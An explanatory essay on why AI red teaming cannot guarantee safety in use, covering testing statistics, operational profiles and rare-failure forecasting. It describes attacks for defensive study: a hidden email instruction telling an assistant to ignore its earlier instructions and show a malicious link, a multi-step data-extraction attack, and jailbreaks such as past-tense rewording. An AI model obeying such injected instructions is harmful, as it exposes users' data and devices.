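# The limits of red teaming: what controlled tests of AI systems find, and why failures still occur in use

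## What red teaming is and what a finding must do to prevent a failure

Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs or situations that make a system fail or let someone misuse it. In AI, the system is usually a language model or a product built around one. Testers try to make it do things its developer meant to rule out, such as explaining how to commit a crime, handing over private data, or following instructions that a stranger has planted in a document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of security terms defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", which leaves much unspecified. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming (CSET,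 2025). The international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming only in April 2025, and its scope includes definitions and terminology.

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. Red teams were meant to challenge an institution's assumptions by "thinking like the enemy", a phrase that recurs in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). In the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams work on the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much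 the same purpose. AI developers took the term from computer security, where a red team tries to break into a particular building or network, but its meaning changed. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to "red-team" eight language models. They mostly typed prompts, which CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* likens to stress testing software.

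Red teaming differs from benchmarking in that the testers can change course. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a standard scoring method, so it suits comparisons between models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, points out that a benchmark can only measure harms its writers had already thought of. A red team can follow up an odd answer, design an attack for a specific product, and find a kind of harm that no benchmark covers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks.

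Monitoring observes the system in production, meaning the released system serving real users with its real tools, data and settings. Unlike a red team, which chooses its own inputs, a monitoring team works with live traffic, the requests and conversations that the system receives from users.

### One exercise, from scope to release

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that can read and summarise a user's email. A red team testing this product would start from the possible damage, such as private messages leaving the mailbox or malware reaching the user's computer, and work backwards to who could cause it and how. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as criminals. The model's capabilities narrow the search further. For example, there is little point in hiding instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, if the model is too small to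 decode it.

The organisers also choose the testers, which version of the system they test and which interface they use. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats these as decisions that shape the result. Programmatic access lets testers run thousands of attacks, while the consumer product is closer to what users will encounter.

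A tester then plays a scammer and sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction for the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the link may well appear in it, because language models often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the material they are processing. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Real operations combine several such steps. In one, Microsoft's team used prompts in a little-used language to discover the names of internal functions, planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

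The tester writes down the prompt and the output, or the whole conversation, with a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and the reasons for choosing that level. The severity of a failure depends on where the system will be used. The same model may help with creative writing and summarise patient records, but an error in a patient summary can do far more damage.

At Microsoft the red team's task ends at about this point, because the product teams are the ones with the resources to build a safeguard. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as refusal training, an input filter or a limit on tools. For the email assistant, it might be a filter that strips hidden text, or training that makes the model rank the developer's instructions above anything in a message. In retesting, the original attack must fail repeatedly, since a model can answer the same prompt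 differently each time. New attacks must fail too, and the fix must not have created another vulnerability. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of fixing and retesting, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Finally, somebody decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the product. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check that decision when a developer makes it.

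Red teaming does change what developers release. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generator found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of similar-looking things, could get sexually explicit pictures past the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before launch. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI built mitigations and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voices. At Microsoft, a team found that an attacker could reach internal resources through an outdated component in a video-processing product, and the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are specific, and a benchmark score would not have prompted repairs of this kind.

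People can do all this by hand, or software can do much of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the three parts that automated red teaming typically has: an attacking model, a target and a judge model that decides whether the target's response was unsafe. Automation allows broader testing, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine than on plain cases of hate speech. Many developers combine the two approaches, using human prompts as seeds for thousands of machine-written variants. Outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks and some independence from it, but using them takes a good deal of money and time.

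### Three jobs under one name

"Red teaming" refers to three tasks that require different evidence. The oldest is discovering failure modes, the distinct ways a system goes wrong. A single clear example is enough for this task. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a kind of "existence proof" and do not object to it.

They object to using red teaming to estimate how often a system fails. The usual measure, the attack success rate, has a misleading name. In the jailbreaking studies they examine (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get round a model's refusals), it normally gives the share of attack goals achieved, however many attempts each one took. One published comparison on a Llama 2 model reported a rate of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an established one, but the new method sampled 392 responses per goal and kept the most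 promising, while the established method sampled only one. If a request succeeds one time in a hundred on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98, so the difference in the number of tries could explain a large part of the gap.

The judge's mistakes also distort the measured rate. If the true probability of a successful attack is α, and the judge flags a fraction *t* of real successes and a fraction *f* of harmless responses, the expected measured rate is *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have an α of 0.5, with a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, and one system looks safer although both are equally vulnerable. Even an accurate rate would describe only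 the attacks in the test. Turning it into a failure rate for users also requires the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use.

The remaining job is assurance, which means giving a regulator, a customer or the public grounds to believe that a system is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from 13 countries, defines assurance as determining whether a system performs as intended. This requires specifying the desired behaviour, checking that the specification meets people's needs, and justifying the belief that the system satisfies it. A red team's report can contribute to the justification, but it cannot supply the specification or show that it meets people's needs.

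CSET warns that people often treat a red team's result as a guarantee, when it only indicates how a model might fail. If a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, listeners tend to hear that the model will be safe afterwards, though the company has only promised to look for problems. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. One harmful output shows that harmful outputs are possible, but ruling them out would require testing every input in every setting, on a system that may respond differently on the next try. Bengio and colleagues likewise caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources.

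CSET adds that a red-teaming result holds only for the version, settings and attack methods used at the time, so it does not accept red teaming as a replacement for continuous monitoring. CSET also holds that red teaming measures security without improving it. That is true of the test alone, but security can improve when people use the findings to make repairs, as the DALL-E case illustrates.

### From a finding to a harm that does not happen

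Red teaming prevents a harm in production only if the team finds the failure, someone fixes it, the fix covers variants of the attack, the released version matches the one the team tested, and real use resembles the test.

Whether the team finds the failure depends on who is on the team and how the test is set up. Bengio and colleagues list the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change the outcome.

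Fixing what testers find is as much an organisational task as a technical one. Majumdar and colleagues say a company need not address every risk its testers raise, but it should track the findings, rank them, act on them and verify the result. Without that, they say, red teaming is a performance. Withholding a feature or delaying a launch counts as a fix here, since either keeps the harm from users.

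Variants of a recorded failure are harder to prevent. Engineers can usually reproduce a conventional software flaw and identify its cause. When a prompt draws a harmful response from a language model, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. A developer can therefore block the recorded prompt without removing the failure mode. In one example cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers got past safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

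Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off between testing early and testing the version that will be released. Testing a model without its safeguards shows early what it is capable of, but that version does not represent the product. A pre-release version with all its safeguards is closer, but may still lack the usage-policy enforcement and abuse detection used in production. Only the released system is fully representative, and by then users already have it. Developers also often update models and the products around them after launch. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore calls on evaluators to report the system version and test set-up along with the result.

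CSET observes that most exercises test a model in isolation, although many of the harms people worry about arise when it exchanges data with other services. Majumdar and colleagues add that users in production often behave in ways the developers did not expect, and that some faults appear only under particular loads.

A failure is prevented only if all five conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held. The process would then prevent 0.9⁵ of failures, or about 59 per cent, and let through about two in five, even though no step was conspicuously weak.

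Different kinds of evidence apply to different links in the chain. The statistics of rare failures, and experiments on models that can tell a test from real use, concern whether a team finds the failure at all. Attackers who change their methods test whether a fix covers variants of the failure. Comparisons of simulated users with real ones, and of forecasts with live traffic, concern how closely the test resembles use. Interviews with red teamers help explain what happens between a finding and a fix, and testing after release covers versions that have changed. Reports of failures in released systems may reveal a break in any link.

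Two claims about red teaming need separate tests. The strong claim is that red teaming cannot prevent failures in production. Taken literally, this is false if a team has even once found a failure that would have reached users and fixed it so that it did not. The weak claim is that red teaming cannot guarantee the absence of failures in production. Disproving it would take a test that covered everything the released system will encounter, or an equivalent proof. A long list of failures that testers missed supports the weak claim but is very little evidence for the strong one, because a failure caught before release leaves no incident to report.

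## Finding faults and estimating reliability are different tasks

How much harm a repair prevents depends on how often people would have run into the failure, and a red team's list of findings does not show how often that would be. Software engineers argued about this problem long before today's language models existed. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of testing a program by how often the program would still fail in use after the testers had repaired everything they found.

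In debug testing, testers look for faults regardless of how often real use would trigger them. They choose inputs they suspect may cause failures, such as extreme values or heavy loads. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, in the proportions in which real users would supply them, and observe which ones cause failures. Red teaming is mostly debug testing. For example, a tester writes to a chatbot in a little-used language because the safeguards may be weak there, no matter how many users would do the same.

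The proportions that an operational tester needs are the operational profile. Write *Q*(*t*) for the probability that a request from a real user is the input *t*. The failure rate θ, meaning the chance that the next request makes the program fail, is the sum of *Q*(*t*) over every input on which it fails. Frankl and colleagues sort those inputs into groups, each of which a single repair would put right. If each group counts as one fault, and the groups do not overlap, the sum becomes

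θ = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₘ

where *q*ᵢ is the probability that a request from real use triggers fault *i*. The program gets through *N* requests without failing with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. The number of faults has no importance of its own here, and a program with a thousand faults can be more reliable than a program with one.

### When each kind of testing gives the more reliable program

In the simplest case, the program has one fault, which a request in real use triggers with probability *q* and a debug tester triggers with probability *d* on each test. After *T* tests, and a repair if the fault has appeared, the expected failure rate is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ for debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ for operational testing. For the same number of tests, debug testing therefore leaves a lower expected failure rate whenever *d* is larger than *q*, but operational testing can still be better value if its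 tests are cheaper. If one request in 10,000 triggers the fault and an expert finds it on one try in 50, the expert is better value unless each expert try costs more than about 200 times as much as a randomly sampled test.

With several faults, the expected failure rate after debug testing is the sum of the terms *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ, so being good at finding a fault barely lowers the rate if its *q*ᵢ is tiny. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers find and repair one fault after another but the program hardly becomes more reliable, because users almost never encounter the faults the testers are good at finding.

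In one numerical example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one large fault, triggered by 1 request in 100, and five small ones, each triggered by 1 in 1,000. The failure rate is 0.015 and the target is 0.010, so the testers must repair either the large fault or all five small ones. An operational tester runs six random tests. A debug tester also runs six, one aimed at each fault, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting each small fault and a 1 per cent chance of hitting the large one. The debug tester has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, against 9 per cent for the operational tester, but is less likely to reach the target (4.1 per cent against 5.8). The average failure rate after repairs is slightly lower with debug testing, at 0.0124 against 0.0144, so the better method depends on whether the goal is a lower average or reaching the target. Frankl and colleagues admit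 that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that a method can be much more likely to find faults and still be less likely to reach a reliability target.

The number of tests matters too. In another of their examples, debug testers quickly find the one large fault but are poor at finding nineteen small ones. Debug testing gives a lower expected failure rate until about 1,300 tests, when operational testing overtakes it. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing.

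Debug testing is most useful when all the remaining faults show up very rarely in use. Random sampling then has almost no chance of exposing any of them, and Frankl and colleagues call debug testing the only option that offers some hope of improvement. Debug testing still cannot demonstrate the improvement, which would take operational testing on a scale they consider infeasible.

### Twenty rare faults and one common one

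Suppose a system has 21 faults. One request in 1,000 triggers the first, and one in 10 million triggers each of the other 20. A red team finds the 20 rare faults but misses the common one, so the developer repairs only the rare ones.

| | Faults | Failures per 10 million requests | Harm, if a rare failure is 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rare faults | 20 | 20 | 200,000 |
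| Share removed by repairing the rare faults | 95% | 0.2% | 95% |

The team can truthfully report that it has removed 95 per cent of the known faults, but users would notice no difference, because 10,000 of every 10,020 failures would still occur. Anyone who judges the work by counting findings will mistake this for success.

The better choice of repairs changes in the last column, which accounts for harm. Frankl and colleagues measured a fault's importance only by how often it makes the program fail, and noted in a footnote that consequences can vary greatly from one fault to another. Suppose the common failure is a clumsy summary, which causes one unit of harm, and each rare failure is 10,000 times as harmful, perhaps because the model gives usable help with a serious crime. The twenty repairs then remove about 95 per cent of the expected harm. They reduce expected harm more than repairing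 the common fault does whenever a rare failure is over 500 times as harmful as the common one.

This is the best case for red teaming, and operational testing could not practically have done the same job. Ten thousand requests sampled from real use would almost certainly expose the common fault, but have only about a 2 per cent chance of exposing any of the twenty. Repairing the common fault would cut failures by 99.8 per cent but harm by only 5 per cent. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the general point that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and an unreliable one can be safe if its frequent failures are harmless.

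Deliberate misuse strengthens the case, because the one-in-10-million figure applies to people who trigger a fault by accident. Someone who knows how to trigger the fault can do so at will, so the operational profile of ordinary users is a poor guide to how often that person will cause a failure.

The argument depends on how severe the faults are, and the factor of 10,000 is somebody's judgement. A team that finds twenty rare, mild faults has achieved very little. So the risk level a tester assigns to each finding is a better guide to the harm prevented than the number of findings.

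### How rare most faults were in IBM's software

Real software can be at least as lopsided as the example. The classic evidence is Ed Adams's 1984 study of nine of IBM's most widely used products. Adams examined every failure report over several years and traced each to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, arranged the data by the average time a user would wait before a given fault caused a failure.

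About a third of the faults, 33.4 per cent, belonged to a class that caused a failure once in 5,000 years of use. Together with the next class, which caused a failure once in 1,580 years, they accounted for 61.6 per cent of the repairs but only 2.9 per cent of the failures a typical user would see. Faults that caused a failure at least once every five years accounted for 1.4 per cent of the repairs and 53.7 per cent of the failures. The share of faults in the 5,000-year class varied little across the nine products, from 31.2 to 34.3 per cent. Some later accounts give a higher figure for this class. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60 per cent, which matches Cobb and Mills's table only if the 1,580-year class is included.

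Cobb and Mills used the data to argue against coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through a program. They calculated that the next repair from testing on typical use lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as the next repair from coverage testing. They were promoting a development method built on testing typical use, and their calculation assumes that coverage testers are as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. It also counts all failures as equally bad. Neither assumption holds for a red team that looks for the worst outcomes.

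In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2020) calls Adams's data set tiny, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had those records because it charged by machine usage. Adams's study is good evidence that faults can differ enormously in how often they matter, but we cannot use it to work out the proportions for a language model.

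### Staged scenarios and ordinary miles

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice. They can use operational testing, counting failures per mile of ordinary driving, real or simulated. Or they can stage difficult situations in a simulator or on a proving ground, which is closer to debug testing. The industry favours staged scenarios because showing by mileage alone that serious incidents are rare enough would take millions or billions of miles.

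Zhao and colleagues applied the 1998 model to this choice and found that neither method is always better. The better one depends on how common the dangerous kind of scenario is on real roads. Suppose developers can run 10,000 tests, and divide driving into 100 kinds of scenario with 100 tests each. The car has one fault, which affects one in 100 situations of a single kind. Scenario testing then misses the fault with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that kind of scenario makes up one in 10,000 real driving situations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain it about once and miss the fault 99 per cent of the time. If it makes up a tenth of real driving, the sample will contain it about 1,000 times, and the chance of missing the fault is less than one in 10,000.

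A red team makes a similar guess when it divides its time among categories of harm. Spending equal time on each category works well if the dangerous category is rare in live traffic, but wastes effort if the problem is in something users do constantly.

Simulation adds another uncertainty, because the failure rate in a simulator may differ from the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues give a made-up example with 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations, or 2.25 per cent. They want 95 per cent confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these samples give only 83 per cent. They also warn that even a simulator with the right failure rate may produce quite different failures from those on the road. Similar rates are therefore weak evidence that developers are fixing the failures that happen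 in use.

### The same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another

Xingyu Zhao, who led the work on cars, has since applied the distinction to language models. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and operational testing to the driving exam. Benchmarks made of deliberately difficult tasks are mostly debug testing. They expose weaknesses, but their questions are not chosen to match what a particular group of users will ask.

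The operational profile depends on the users as much as on the system, so one model has many failure rates. In tests by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. To take an invented example, a user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten would get a wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get one about 41 per cent of the time. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance whether a refusal is acceptable.

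Anyone who claims that an AI system is reliable has to specify its users, the unit of use, the failures that count and the version of the service. Under the rule Zhao sketches for a customer-support assistant, a version is acceptable only if there is 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing conversations end in a serious failure. An estimated failure rate of 1.8 per cent with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent would not support acceptance, because the upper bound is above the limit. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's full scheme in practice. The statistical method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not apply to agents that carry memory from one step to the next.

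Results from debug testing can contribute to such an estimate if the testers know how likely they were to choose each input. If they sampled some kind of request 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on that kind of request counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique is called importance sampling, and Zhao points out that weighting cannot make up for kinds of request the testers never tried. Most manual red teaming results can't be weighted this way, because a person who follows up an odd answer on a hunch doesn't know how likely they were to try that prompt.

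Testers can instead guide the search with some knowledge of real use. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed looking for small input changes that make a neural network err, but only around inputs that users are likely to supply. Otherwise, they argued, testers may spend their effort on failures that hardly ever occur. The paper was a research plan without experiments. It left out malicious attackers, whose behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution, so the method suits accidental failures better than security.

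### When a fault is not a line of code

All the sums so far treat a repair as deleting one term and leaving the others unchanged. Frankl and colleagues knew that this was a simplification even for ordinary programs. Programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and two programmers may choose different changes that prevent somewhat different sets of failures. The model assumes that everyone makes the same repair and that no repair causes a new failure. IBM's experience casts doubt on the second assumption. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that the cause of a failure had, in most cases, been introduced during an attempt to fix another failure.

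Neural networks fit the model even less well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, observe that finding a fault with one specific input hardly helps to debug a deep neural network. They add that developers expect some wrong answers, because a network fitted too closely to its training examples does worse on new ones. There is usually no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining a network changes numbers that also affect its answers to unrelated requests.

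It is then safer to stop counting faults and look at inputs. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the model fails on input *t*, which need not be 0 or 1 because the model's answers vary. A repair changes the failure rate by the sum, over all inputs, of

*Q*(*t*) × [*p*after(*t*) − *p*before(*t*)]

The terms are negative where the repair worked and positive where it made something worse. For example, a developer might repair one of the rare faults, which occurs in one request in 10 million, by training the model to refuse anything resembling the attack. If the model then also refuses one harmless request in 100,000, the repair creates 100 failures for each one it removes. It may still be worth making, because with the earlier weights it prevents at least 100 times as much harm as it causes, provided a needless refusal is no worse than a clumsy summary. For a mild fault, the same repair would leave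 users worse off.

The repair may also work for only some versions of a request, because versions that look identical to a person can carry very different risks. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of a Llama 2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

There is some evidence that training can have side effects, though not from repairs made after red teaming. Zhao describes a study in which Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often and more consistent across prompts, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more harm a convincing error does than an admission of ignorance. The study does not show how large the side effects of a typical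 safety fix are.

Some repairs behave like ordinary ones. Microsoft's fix to its video-processing product closed one vulnerability without any retraining. Taking away an assistant's permission to send email is similar, because it removes a feature and everyone can see the loss. The trouble is greatest with retraining and with filters that must classify requests by their likely meaning.

After a repair of that sort, the team can rerun the attacks to check whether the harmful answers have stopped. To learn what else has changed, it needs a sample of ordinary requests, which a developer may be able to get by replaying past conversations. Somebody then has to judge the answers, which can cost more than running the tests. Li and colleagues reduced this work by choosing inputs according to the activity in a network's last hidden layer. In their experiments, they needed only about half as many labelled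 inputs as simple random sampling for the same precision.

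## How rare failures pass a test and appear at scale

Testing a system on a sample of ordinary requests can show how often it fails, but only if it fails often enough for failures to appear in the sample. If every test passes, the failure rate could still be anywhere between zero and a limit that depends on the number of tests. In a heavily used service, a rate near that limit can mean thousands of failures a day.

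### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials, each of which fails with probability θ. All of them pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on θ is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − θ) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, log(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so

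θ ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 is for 95 per cent confidence, and for 90 per cent it would be 2.3. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software agents trained by trial and error, uses the exact formula for the limit, θ = 1 − δ^(1/*n*), where δ is 0.1 for 90 per cent confidence. At that confidence, about 45 clean runs show that an agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time. One failure in the *n* tests raises the 95 per cent limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

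Much lower failure rates require far more tests, as the table shows for a service that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit | Chance that a system failing once in a million passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 99.97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 97% |
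| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 | 5% |

A developer with 3,000 clean tests therefore cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. A system that fails once in a million requests will almost certainly pass all 3,000 tests and then fail about ten times a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion requests a day, the same failure rate produces 1,000 daily failures.

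Public safety tests are at the small end of this range. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000, it will give no harmful answers on the 313-prompt StrongREJECT test 73.1 per cent of the time. A clean result on all 2,100 prompts of the largest test would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 1 in 700. The tests are better at finding common failures. A test with 299 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure when the true rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight tests have at least that many prompts.

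### Why the rule does not fit red-team prompts

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and sampled from the population the conclusion is about. Red teamers choose prompts because they suspect trouble, and they often write dozens of variations on one idea, which may all succeed or fail together. If 3,000 red-team prompts cause no failures, 3/3,000 is not an upper limit on the failure rate in live traffic, because that rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use.

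The true limit could be lower or higher. If every kind of failure were at least 1,000 times as likely on a red-team prompt as on a live request, 3,000 independent red-team prompts without a failure would put the upper limit for live traffic at one in a million. Establishing the same limit with ordinary requests would take 3 million of them without a failure. As with importance sampling, though, this reasoning doesn't hold for kinds of request the testers never tried. If the safeguards fail on one live request in 500, always in a language other than English, a red team that writes only in English will find no failures however many prompts it tries.

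Some methods search for failures and estimate their frequency at the same time. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample prompts from a precisely defined artificial distribution, narrow it in stages towards prompts that produce worse behaviour, and record how much of it remains at each stage. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long answers. They warn that these estimates apply to the artificial distribution, not to deployment.

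### One prompt, many answers

A prompt that passes once may fail the next time, because a language model's output is usually partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the safety verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B answer with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. The two matched for only 92.5 per cent of prompts. With three answers per prompt instead of one, agreement rose to 95 per cent.

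Failures can be much too rare to show up in 20 answers. Angell and colleagues asked five small open-weight models the 313 StrongREJECT questions, which are openly harmful but use no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

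Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of questions even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that.

The wording of a question can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million for the original question to 19 per cent for the most dangerous rewrite. A tester who had tried only the original would have had no reason to worry.

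Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effects of repetition and rewording together. They tested 18 recent models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four versions of a task, and every model answered each prompt six times. They then calculated how often a model is right on one try, and how often it would be right 16 times out of 16, with four tries at each version. The last column below shows what the second figure would be if every try had the same chance of success, independent of the other tries.

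| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by under 7 points on a single try, but by more than 29 points when a model must be right on all 16 tries. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Opus would score 67.4 per cent on all 16 tries. Both models are still more consistent than they would be if each try were independent, because their failures cluster on particular prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

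In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined. Anyone who tested only one of those three would have thought the task was almost solved.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The study also measured correctness rather than safety. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time still applies to safety testing, because a safeguard has to work every time.

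### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries is more likely to cause harm in use than one that does so once in a billion, although both will probably pass a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used differences like this to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had occurred.

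The elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that a model produces a specified bad behaviour when it answers a given input once. Testers can estimate *p* by sampling many answers to that input. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate *p* directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word of that sentence.

For *n* queries, the worst-query risk is the largest of the *n* elicitation probabilities. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once:

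1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. With 30,000 queries that each have a 0.0001 probability of producing a failure, that chance is about 95 per cent.

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries contains no direct evidence about the worst query in 100,000, so they look for a pattern in the highest values and extend it. They first convert each probability to a score:

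ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never lead to a probability above 1. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues use ordinary least squares to fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test.

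Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, and the logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*, so

−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with a minus sign before *b*, but that sign does not follow from the previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use a plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The final step turns the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

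For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. The scores are −2.220 and −1.933, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.288. (In the formula, *a* is about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4.) Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries takes two more tenfold increases, which raise the score to −1.357, or a probability of about 0.02. The calculation is easier in powers of ten. The exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, from −4 to −3, then to −2.25 and −1.69, and 10 to the power −1.69 is about 0.02.

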